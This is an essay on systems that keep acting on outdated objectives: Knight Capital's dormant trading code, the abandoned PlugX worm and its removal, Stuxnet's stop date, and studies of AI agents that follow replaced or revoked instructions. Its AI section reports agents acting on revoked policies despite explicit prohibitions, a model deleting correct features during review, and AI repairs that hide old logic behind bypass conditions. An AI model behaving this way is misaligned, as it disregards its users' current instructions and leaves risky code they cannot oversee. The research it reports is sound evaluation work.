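When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders in rapid sequence and did not stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. The technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is often sensible, but customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", which now activated the Power Peg code on those seven servers too.

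| | |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that Power Peg processed | 212 |
| Duration | about 45 minutes |
| Child orders sent | millions |
| Trades | over 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | more than 397 million |
| Unwanted shares bought | about $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Unwanted shares sold short | about $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Loss | more than $460 million |
| SEC penalty | $12 million |

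That is about 19,000 trades for each customer order, or 1,500 a second. Knight had to sell the shares it had bought and buy the shares it had sold short, meaning sold without owning them. Its own orders had helped to move prices, so it had presumably bought many shares at inflated prices and sold others too cheaply.

Knight's trades also affected the prices other investors got, some for the worse and others for the better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Knight's share price fell by three-quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival, helped to rescue the firm and later merged with it.

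### Stale objective or faulty code?

The SEC rightly calls the Power Peg code "defective". Nobody at Knight had ever wanted a function that kept trading after an order was complete, so the excess trading would not have served the firm even on the day the objective was set.

The fault came from changes around Power Peg. Its programmers had written it to send child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was full. They assumed that the counter would be there and that a "yes" flag meant somebody wanted Power Peg. Knight changed its plans in 2003, moved the counter in 2005, and gave the flag a new meaning in 2012. Power Peg still followed its original instructions, although neither assumption was true any longer.

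The loss required both later changes. If the counter had still worked, the eighth server would probably have filled the 212 orders by an outdated method and stopped. Nothing would have activated Power Peg if Knight had used a new flag.

Knight's staff remembered enough about the function to plan its replacement, but they did not know that one server still had it ready to run or that the function could no longer stop.

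### What would have prevented the loss

Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have been the most reliable fix, because no later mistake could have reactivated it. The programmers would have had to save the counter for their other application or write a new one, but they would have known they were doing so. Old code often stays because deleting it takes work and may break something that depends on it, while leaving it seems harmless.

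A deletion also has to remove every copy of the code. The 2012 update was meant to delete Power Peg, but it missed one of the eight servers. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have caught the omission. Testing Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter.

Each of these measures deals with a particular mistake, while a limit on total exposure works whatever the mistake is, if it blocks further orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. The main monitoring tool showed positions without their limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Stopping the orders therefore depended on somebody watching the screen, knowing the limit and acting.

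The purchases and short sales add up to a *gross position* of $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the account's limit. The table roughly estimates how much a working limit could have saved, assuming the position grew at a steady pace and the loss grew in proportion.

| Limit on gross position | Time until orders stop | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | under 1 second | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
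| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The real pace was uneven, partly because the attempted fix activated more servers. Still, even a generous limit would have prevented most of the loss. The limit would have had to apply to the gross position, because the net position, purchases minus short sales, was only $350 million. One trading group at Knight already had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies from trading when losses passed a limit.

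The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This check could have blocked the first excess order. It would have served as a second counter, placed where changes to Power Peg could not disconnect it.

Knight had no written procedure for halting a system that was trading wrongly. The SEC held that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect such a system from the market. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting SMARS after five minutes and looking for the cause afterwards would have saved roughly $400 million.

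### What the market access rule already required

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to meet all of its requirements by the end of November 2011, eight months before the loss. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would take the whole firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, or that appear to be errors or duplicates. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

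The rule does not mention unused code, so the SEC relied on the broader duty to keep "reasonably designed" controls. It found that Knight had no such controls to prevent code it no longer meant to use from being activated.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. But its first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise after the market opened on Monday. It responded by adding a check of the test data to a checklist and changing the system involved, but did not consider what would stop other systems from sending bad orders.

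The case was the SEC's first under the rule. Daniel Hawke, who headed the SEC unit that investigated it, said brokers must ask, for each component, what "safety nets are in place to limit the harm it could cause" (SEC, 2013).

A limit can also be set too high to be useful. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a cap of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could be 63 times the normal daily volume. Merrill's erroneous orders disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. The firm paid $12.5 million, slightly more than Knight. But a limit set too low blocks customers' legitimate orders, so firms have a reason to set limits high.

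The *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommends checking that automatic blocks actually trigger and keeping evidence of why each limit is still appropriate. It also recommends reviewing the automated controls that reverse temporary increases in credit limits. These controls make the increases expire, so that an exception made for one busy day doesn't become permanent. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that some firms still set unreasonable thresholds.

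### Do AI agents leave old code behind?

People wrote and abandoned Power Peg, but AI agents now do much of this kind of maintenance. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI systems' repairs with human developers' repairs of the same software. On the 197 tasks that all five solved, the AI systems left in place, in the average task, 28% to 35% of the lines that the developers had deleted.

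In 29% of the AI repairs that passed the tests, the system kept the old logic and added a condition that bypassed it. Most often, the new condition handled the reported problem and the old code still ran in every other case. Knight's servers were similar in that the old code was still there and a flag controlled whether it ran. A later programmer who changes such a condition could reactivate code that everyone thought was obsolete.

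Ordinary tests rarely detect leftover code, because they check what a program does, not what code it contains. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose 34 tasks that involved deleting a lot of code and added a check that failed if a specified piece of old code remained. Four newer models passed the original tests in 86 of 136 attempts, but 29 of those repairs still contained the old code. Some of those 29 may have been valid alternatives, since keeping a line that a developer deleted is not always a mistake.

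Telling an agent to delete more is not a safe remedy. In another test by the same researchers, deletion was the whole task, and explicitly telling the models to delete without workarounds made little difference. Giving them the exact lines to delete helped, but some then deleted too much. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) found a more serious case of excessive deletion. Asked to review and fix changes that were already correct, Claude Fable 5.1 removed the new feature in 5 of 25 runs. When an external checker reported no problems, the model left the changes alone every time.

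There is also evidence that AI agents add no more unnecessary code than people do. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, removed each block of new code from 7,660 successful repairs by 18 models and reran the tests. On the larger of their two benchmarks, 89% of the code blocks in an agent's average repair were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86% for human developers. Under a stricter standard that also covered untested behaviour, human developers had the higher share of necessary code. These results concern unnecessary additions, so they do not contradict the finding that agents leave old code in place.

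None of these studies tracked the code after it was deployed, so they show how agents could create more dormant functions, but not how often those functions would cause accidents. Agents can also help remove dormant functions. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a project to remove old flags at the delivery company DoorDash, and cites the Knight case. But cleaning up the source code would not have been enough at Knight, because the new version had already dropped Power Peg but was not copied to the eighth server.

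## PlugX, a computer worm its operators left running

Knight Capital owned the servers that ran Power Peg, so it could have unplugged them at any time. A computer *worm*, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, runs on other people's computers, and whoever released it can leave without shutting it down. That seems to have happened with one version of PlugX, a program that gives intruders remote control of Windows computers. By September 2023, the server meant to command this version had stopped responding. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024), of the French security firm Sekoia, describe taking over the server's internet address for $7. Infected computers were soon contacting them about 1,000 times a second.

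### Spreading without orders

Hackers linked to China have used PlugX since at least 2008, according to The Hacker News (2024). The self-spreading version dates from 2020 and comes from a group known as Mustang Panda. The Chinese government paid the group to develop it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. It travels on USB drives, probably to reach computers that organisations keep off the internet for security.

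On an infected drive, the worm moves the user's files into a hidden folder and leaves a shortcut with the drive's name. Clicking the shortcut opens the files as usual, but it also copies the worm to the computer and sets it to run at every startup. The worm then checks every 30 seconds for another USB drive to infect, SecurityWeek reports. It also copies some of the computer's files to a hidden folder on the drive and contacts its server for commands.

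The operators are involved only in the worm's contact with the server. After they left, nobody chose which files to steal or what else to install, but the worm could still infect new drives without instructions. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* reported outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria before Sekoia intervened.

Sekoia thinks the operators probably gave up because the worm had spread to more machines than one server could manage. This is a guess, and Aimé and Meslay list the worm's real purpose among their unanswered questions. If the purpose was to spy on particular organisations, the objective was partly wrong from the start, because the worm was set to infect every drive, whether it belonged to a ministry or a student. Infecting a ministry would still have served the operators in 2020, but after they left, no infection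 did, because nobody was collecting the files.

### How many machines

Sekoia turned the address into a *sinkhole*, a server researchers run at an address that malware contacts. Sekoia checked that each request had PlugX's distinctive format, then recorded the sender's internet address and country. Over six months it recorded more than 2.5 million addresses from over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. In a one-day snapshot, about 15 countries accounted for more than 80% of infections. Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States were among the worst affected, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*.

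The worm doesn't assign an identifier to each infected machine, so counting IP addresses can overstate or understate the number of infections. A laptop that gets a new address every day would count about 180 times over six months, while 50 infected computers behind one office router would count only once.

The daily figure is probably the better guide to how many machines were active. At 95,000 addresses a day, Sekoia would have recorded about 17 million daily sightings in six months, an average of about seven days for each of the 2.5 million addresses. Few owners knew about the infection, so most probably did not remove it within a week, and many of the 2.5 million addresses probably belonged to machines already counted under another address. SecurityWeek also gives an average of 20,000 new infections a day, which is hard to reconcile with a daily count that was still only just over 100,000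 in April 2024. New addresses may have inflated the 20,000 figure too. But the sinkhole could not count infected computers that never went online, including the isolated ones the worm was probably built to reach.

### Anyone could take over

The abandoned worm left private files on drives that people might lend or lose. A greater danger was that someone else would take control of it. PlugX encrypts its messages, but part of the key is the same in every copy and the server supplies the rest. The worm cannot verify who runs the server. Anyone who acquired the server's address or could intercept traffic to it could therefore have installed other malware on the infected machines.

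The same weakness allowed Sekoia to intervene. If PlugX had accepted only commands signed by its makers, taking over the address would not have let criminals hijack it or let Sekoia send it a command to delete itself.

Someone has since revived another abandoned worm, Retadup, in this way. It also spreads on USB drives, and law enforcement seized its servers in 2019, according to *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026), by the security company Kaspersky. About five years later, someone began re-registering the domain names that the worm contacts and using them to install new malware. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reports that Kaspersky protected about 15,000 computers from the revived worm, mostly in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia. It is unclear whether the new operator is Retadup's original author.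 Seizing a worm's servers does not protect the machines that are still infected unless someone keeps control of its domain names.

### Two ways to delete it

PlugX has a built-in command that makes it delete itself. Sekoia could send this command in a single reply, identical for every infected computer. But the command does not clean USB drives, so a user could reinfect a computer by opening an infected drive. Aimé and Meslay therefore wrote a removal program that could also clean drives.

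| | Built-in command | Removal program |
|---|---|---|
| Replies needed from the server | 1 | 6 |
| Removes the worm from the computer | Yes | Yes |
| Removes the worm from USB drives | No | Only from drives plugged in at the time |
| Effect on files on the drive | None | Moves the user's files back and deletes the copies the worm had collected |

Aimé and Meslay call the second method "very intrusive". It moves files on a plugged-in drive that the owner may be using, which carries some risk of damage, and the researchers could not ask the owner first. Neither method could reach an offline computer or an unplugged drive. The researchers concluded that the way the worm spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

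### Means without authority

Sekoia could now stop the worm on any machine that contacted the sinkhole, but it had no authority to do so because the machines belonged to other people, in more than 170 countries. The US law that the FBI later cited against the hackers makes it a crime to damage a computer intentionally by sending it a command without authorisation, and defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or programs. Read literally, that might cover a well-meant removal program that rearranged files on somebody's drive.

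Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to disinfect computers in their countries and offered to do it for them, which it called "sovereign disinfection". A country would send a list of the networks it wanted cleaned. For three months, the sinkhole would answer any PlugX request from those networks with a removal command. The lists named networks because some computers reach the internet through another country, for example by satellite, so their IP addresses alone could place them in the wrong jurisdiction.

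French judicial authorities began their operation on 18 July 2024, working with Europol, the EU's police agency. Within days, it had helped about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria. Sekoia also built a website where officials could see the infections in their country and choose which to remove. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data, 22 expressed interest in removal and ten carried it out. Those ten mostly used the simpler, less intrusive method.

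### The FBI's nine warrants

In the United States, the FBI obtained a warrant to delete PlugX from infected computers under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The rule lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers in other districts if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. The warrant treated the malware as evidence and as a tool of the crime, so deleting it counted as seizing it. The FBI had already sought a Rule 41 warrant against a network of computers infected with the spying program Snake (Forry, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41*).

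An FBI agent explained the procedure in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, filed in December 2024 for the ninth warrant. French police, who by then had access to the server, would work with the FBI to get each infected computer's address and send the self-delete command to those in the United States. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or send any of their contents back. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI's authority lapsed unless a judge renewed it. The first warrant dated from 28 August 2024 and the last expired on 3 January 2025.

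The Stack's *PlugX* notes that the computers' owners knew nothing about this while it was happening. The FBI argued that publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware and do more damage. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Sekoia had publicly described the takeover and the delete command in April 2024 and the Paris prosecutor had announced the French operation in July. The hackers could have read about both before the first US warrant.

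Secrecy also had a drawback, because the self-delete command left USB drives infected. If the FBI cleaned a computer in September, its owner could have reinfected it in October by plugging in an infected drive. An early warning would have given the owner a reason to check the drive. The FBI planned to notify owners through their internet providers, but asked the court to let it wait until 11 January 2025.

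### How much they removed

The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. A few weeks earlier, Sekoia had reported a count for the ten countries of 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, or almost 11 per address. Some addresses presumably had several infected computers behind them, and some computers may have been reinfected.

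The two totals may overlap, since both operations used the same server. Even if they don't, they add up to about 9,800, roughly a tenth of the addresses that contacted Sekoia on a single day in early 2024. In a 26 December 2024 update quoted by The Hacker News, Sekoia explained that the countries asking for removal were not the most infected ones, and that some had listed only specific networks or addresses. The operation also covered only one of the four servers that Aimé and Meslay linked to the worm.

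The worm seems to have kept coming back. The US total averages about 33 deletions a day over 128 days. According to the affidavit, there was "a consistent rate of disinfection" up to mid-December, and many US computers were still infected. If the FBI had been working through a fixed set of computers that were often online, it would have reached most of them in the first few weeks and the rate would have dropped. Reinfection from USB drives would produce a steady rate, although computers that rarely go online could also explain part of it.

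Outsiders were thus able to remove the worm from the computers they reached. But they needed a cheap IP address, a weakness in the malware, a built-in delete command and the consent of each country's government, and most of the affected governments did not take part.

### Stuxnet's stop date

Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme, had an automatic stop condition. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes its goal as reprogramming industrial controllers while hiding the changes from the people running the equipment. Like PlugX, it spread through USB drives, but its code contained a date, 24 June 2012, after which it would no longer infect them. According to Kaspersky's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, that was three years and a day after the release of the first variant then known.

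The date set when the worm would stop spreading. This limit needed no server, so it applied equally to isolated computers, and nobody had to get a warrant or alter a stranger's machine to enforce it.

It did not remove the worm. "The code will still run", Liam O Murchu of the security firm Symantec said in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012), but one of the first things it does is check the date. It reads the date from the computer's own clock, so a machine set to 2010 could presumably have kept infecting drives. An earlier version, Stuxnet 0.5, stopped spreading on 4 July 2009, yet Symantec was still detecting a few dormant copies years later. Someone still had to find and remove what was left, as with a self-destructing mine whose battery has run down.

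The date also came too late to prevent Stuxnet from spreading widely. McCaney (2011), in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*, reported that researchers had traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, but that the worm had spread far beyond its original targets. The date was then still more than a year away. An earlier date would have limited the spread but also given the worm less time to reach computers its makers could not infect directly.

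Stuxnet 0.5 had a second cutoff date, 11 January 2009, after which it stopped contacting its servers. It stopped spreading almost six months later. Symantec reports that all four server addresses have since gone out of use or passed to an unrelated party. Copies with a working cutoff no longer contact those addresses, so a new holder cannot use the addresses to send commands and take over those copies.

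PlugX had no date to stop spreading and no date to stop contacting its server. Its makers compiled one of its files on 7 July 2020, so a limit of three years from that day would have ended its spread two months before Sekoia took over the server's address. The limit would also have worked on isolated networks and forgotten drives, which the removal commands could not reach. But without a second date to end contact with the server, infected computers would still have contacted it every day and run commands from whoever had bought its address for $7.

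## AI agents whose instructions change during the task

PlugX kept infecting drives after its operators had stopped sending commands. An AI agent can keep acting on an old instruction even when its owner is present and has just given it a new one to follow instead.

### What an agent carries forward

A language model has no memory of its previous steps, so before each step the software around it sends it a text. This text usually contains the owner's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the conversation so far, the results from any tools, and the agent's earlier messages and plans. Many agents also have a memory store, from which the software retrieves notes made in earlier conversations.

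Some agents have *skills*, which are reusable procedures for jobs such as filing an expense claim. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a termination condition in its definition of a skill, but this only determines when one run is complete. An expense procedure can finish properly every time and still follow last year's rules, so somebody also has to review old skills and retire the outdated ones.

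When a user withdraws an instruction, the software usually adds the withdrawal to the text the model reads and leaves the original in place. At every later step, the model has to work out again which one applies.

A withdrawn instruction can also continue to affect a task through decisions the agent based on it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to organise an event in Bristol, and the agent chooses a Bristol caterer. The manager then moves the event to Cardiff. Changing "Bristol" to "Cardiff" in the instructions does not remove the caterer from the agent's plan, because the instructions never mentioned the caterer.

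The agent should also keep any earlier work that still applies. The menu, for example, may suit Cardiff just as well. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) calls the right behaviour *selective withdrawal*. The agent suspends only the actions that are no longer justified, keeps the others, and resumes a suspended action once someone has fixed the problem. This takes judgement, because a conclusion may rest on more than one reason. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) likewise notes that withdrawing one piece of evidence may leave enough to support the original answer.

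### How IntentFlux works

IntentFlux, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, measures intent drift, which is the lingering influence of replaced or withdrawn instructions. They took existing tasks that came with a grading method, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases, and split each into separate requirements. A second language model plays a user who arrives at those requirements gradually, changing some along the way. After the last change, the simulated user asks for the answer without repeating the requirements that still apply.

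Let G be the current set of requirements. Adding a requirement g gives G ∪ {g}, deleting g gives G \ {g}, and replacing g with g′ gives (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}. In an invented example, a user wants a list of customers to invite to an event.

| Change | Requirements now in force |
|---|---|
| Start | in Bristol |
| Add "spent over £500" | in Bristol, spent over £500 |
| Add "ordered this year" | in Bristol, spent over £500, ordered this year |
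| Replace "in Bristol" with "in Cardiff" | in Cardiff, spent over £500, ordered this year |
| Delete "spent over £500" | in Cardiff, ordered this year |

If 60 Cardiff customers ordered this year and 25 of them spent over £500, the correct list has 60 names. An agent that still applies the withdrawn £500 minimum will list only 25 and be marked wrong. But if all 60 had spent over £500, the test could not detect whether the agent still applied the minimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

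They tested eight models on 125 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The harder levels contain more replaced and withdrawn requirements. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model got fully correct.

| Model | Whole task in one message | Easy | Medium | Hard | Loss at the hard level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 | 38.4 |
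| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 | 36.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 38.4 |
| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 | 36.0 |

All eight models lost between 34 and 45 percentage points at the hard level. Each loss is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test provides little evidence about which model copes best.

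The first column understates the models' ability. On 42 of the tasks, which involve summarising documents or describing tables, answers earn partial credit and full marks are almost impossible to get. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of them, even when it received everything in a single message. If the same was true of Claude Opus 4.7, it solved 74 of the other 83 tasks when it received everything at once, but only 23 at the hard level.

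### Is it just the length of the conversation?

Language models often do worse in long conversations, and the hard dialogues are longer than the easy ones. In a larger set of tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to calibrate difficulty, easy dialogues averaged 13 turns and hard ones 37.

A control experiment with Qwen3.5-122B tested this explanation. The simulated user stated all the final requirements in the first message and spent the remaining turns confirming that nothing had changed. The control had as many turns as the dialogues with changes, and messages of similar length. Counting partial credit, the model's mean score was 0.778 when it received the task in one message, 0.734 in the control, and 0.469 in the dialogues with changes. Length therefore explains about 0.04 of the 0.31 loss.

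The control does not show that outdated instructions caused all of the rest, because it gives the model every requirement at the start, whereas the dialogues with changes also reveal requirements a few at a time. Gradual disclosure can lower performance even when the user never changes their mind, and *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) cites earlier research in which it did so by about 30%.

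The pattern also varies by task. On the 21 maths problems, the model scored 0.667 both in the control and when instructions changed, apparently because it committed to an answer too early in any long conversation. In the calibration, scores on tool-calling tasks rose slightly as the number of changes increased. Zhang and colleagues read failed dialogues and found that agents had often correctly left out a requirement that the user had deleted. A common mistake in tool-calling tasks was to put a replacement value in the wrong field, even though the agent had registered the change.

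### Which changes do the most damage

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested three kinds of change separately. The simulated user could reveal a new detail, revise an earlier one, or switch to a related task that reused some of the details. Each kind occurred twice in a conversation, and a final test combined all six changes. These are GPT-5.5's scores, in percent:

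| | Maths | Databases | Web search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revising two details lowered GPT-5.5's scores by at most 4 points, and its coding score rose, though on only 50 tasks. Switching tasks lowered its maths and database scores much more. After a switch, the model has to drop the old task but keep the details that still apply, which is harder than replacing one value with another.

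These losses are much smaller than those in IntentFlux, but the conversations were also shorter, with at most seven user turns, and contained fewer outdated requirements. So one correction in a short conversation is probably fairly safe with a recent model, but a long negotiation with many reversals is not.

### Keeping a list of current requirements

Zhang and colleagues also tested a repair called StateForge. After each message, a separate model updates a list of the current requirements, removing whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. The software then inserts the list just before the user's latest message.

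| Method, tested with Qwen3.5-122B | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 0.367 |
| Rolling summary of the conversation (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
| Compressed history (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| List maintained by StateForge | 0.467 |
| True list, supplied by the researchers | 0.549 |
| Whole task in one message | 0.778 |

The score for an ordinary conversation is lower than the 0.469 in the length experiment, presumably because the dialogues differed. Summarising helped little. A summary can preserve both the old and new values, and the model still has to choose between them.

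StateForge recovered 0.100 of the 0.411 that the model had lost, and a perfect list would have recovered another 0.082. The other 0.229, more than half of the loss, remained even when the model had an exact statement of what the user wanted. The old conversation was still in the model's input, including the superseded requirements and any work the model had based on them, and these probably continued to influence the answer.

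The format of the list may not matter much. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428, while two simpler recaps with the same computing budget scored 0.403 and 0.441. These differences could be due to chance, so the experiment supports restating the current requirements but not using StateForge's format in particular.

Users can restate their requirements after changing them. In a live simulation of services such as food delivery and travel booking, the agent scored 0.697 when it received the final request directly, 0.594 when the request changed during the task, and 0.720 when the user restated the full request after the changes. The agent completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three conditions, so the restatement helped only with partly completed tasks.

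*Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) reports a more complete fix in a narrower setting. A small model (8 billion parameters) often went back to obeying coding requirements immediately after the user withdrew them. Keeping a ledger of current requirements eliminated these relapses, but the conversations had at most eight turns.

If the old conversation does the damage, an obvious remedy is to delete it and give the model only the list. That works for a self-contained question, but an agent halfway through a job needs to know what it has already done. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynaRev*, a different team, tested this choice on agents that use websites. When the user's goal changed, their software either left the agent alone or intervened in one of several ways. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the average share of requirements met was:

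| What the software did when the goal changed | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.7% |
| Rewrote the instructions as one current request | 71.8% |
| Rewrote them and cleared the history | 66.3% |
| Rewrote them, cleared the history and restarted the browser | 52.5% |

Starting from scratch worked worst, because the agent had to repeat its work and could run out of steps. A clean, current request worked best when the agent kept its history and its place on the website. This result comes from one model on a subset of the tasks.

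*DynaRev* also covers newer models than the other studies. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fully completed 43% of the 181 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash 43%, Qwen3.8-Flash 39%, Claude Opus 5.5 37% and GPT-6.1 Sol 28%. Most of these failures may have little to do with changing goals. The researchers took 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements and tested what happened when agents got all the requirements at the start. Compared with that, adding requirements gradually improved the score in 32% of cases and worsened it in 28%. They did not run the same comparison for requirements that the user replaced, which would have been a better test of intent drift.

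In one reported failure, an agent correctly worked out that a rule change had made a cheaper option acceptable, but chose the more expensive one anyway.

### When the world changes and the user does not

In IntentFlux, the user announces every change. In *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, May 2026), the user wants the same thing throughout, but the agent's surroundings change. For example, prices change while an agent is buying the cheapest available flight.

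The researchers built 227 tasks, each in a simulated environment with its own tools. For each task they wrote a plan that would succeed if nothing changed, then added a trigger that alters the environment or disables a tool partway through. A checking agent carried out the original plan to confirm that the trigger went off and the plan failed, so an agent cannot pass by sticking to its first plan. Some tasks become impossible after the change, and the agent must recognise this and tell the user to pass them.

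Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 32.2%, GPT-5.4-mini 12.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 5.1%. Three models also got up to eight attempts at each task, and even the best of them solved fewer than half. These figures partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks, but removing the triggers raised the scores of all four models compared.

Hui and colleagues call one of the main failures *stale-state execution*. The agent continues its original plan after the environment has changed, often calling the same tool again with nearly the same inputs. In one case, an agent kept trying to use a route that had been closed. It received error messages but responded by retrying instead of checking whether the situation had changed. Other agents noticed the problem but mistook a new regulation for a technical fault, or stopped at a partial solution without checking that it met the user's needs.

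Training on tasks of this kind raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 10.6% to as much as 27.2%. The researchers edited the training examples so that the agent in them checked its surroundings after a change and verified the result at the end. In a comparison of training methods, the unedited examples brought the model to 23.1%, and editing them added only 2 points. But the edits also cut the number of tool calls per task from 33 to 15, because the model wasted fewer steps.

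### Stale memories

Sometimes nobody reports a change at all. A user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg. The second message does not contradict the first, but an assistant that then suggests a cycling route has missed the point. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios like this and asked three kinds of question about each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models they tested, answered this share correctly:

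| Question | New information about the same fact | New information about a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact is still true | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither fact, but the answer depends on the new one | 71% | 55% |

The leg injury belongs in the right-hand column, because it concerns the user's health and only indirectly affects the commute. Gemini scored 55.2% overall, Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

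The middle row is the most worrying for practical use. Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but it complied with a request that assumed the fact was still true. A user who has forgotten what they told the assistant will make that kind of request.

Some scenarios require a lot of inference. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to realise that they have moved. But the user could also be on holiday, and a cautious assistant might reasonably ask before changing its records, so not every low score reflects a serious fault.

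Separate memory software did not solve the problem. Four of the five existing products that Chao and colleagues tested scored below 10%, although all ran on an older, weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8%. It retrieved the new information for 78% of the direct questions but got more than half of those wrong. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the old entry it should have replaced, but marked only 3% of such entries for updating. The researchers' prototype, which selects what to retire when new information arrives, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. They designed it with this kind of test in mind, so it may do less well elsewhere.

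An agent can keep following an instruction even after it has been explicitly cancelled. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems by marking stored policies as revoked. None of the systems reliably kept revoked policies from the agent, and agents acted on them unsafely even when their prompt explicitly prohibited it. The problem could also spread when an agent wrote a new note based on a revoked policy, because the note wasn't marked as revoked. Querying the same memory again didn't prevent these failures, because the second answer came from the same records.

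*PACMI* (2026) points out that deleting old memories is also a problem, because they may still be needed to answer questions about the past, such as where a user used to live. It proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that a change to one flags the linked ones for review. *Supersede* (2026) found that neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap in keeping facts up to date, but training on the task nearly doubled a small model's accuracy.

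### Steady or easy to redirect?

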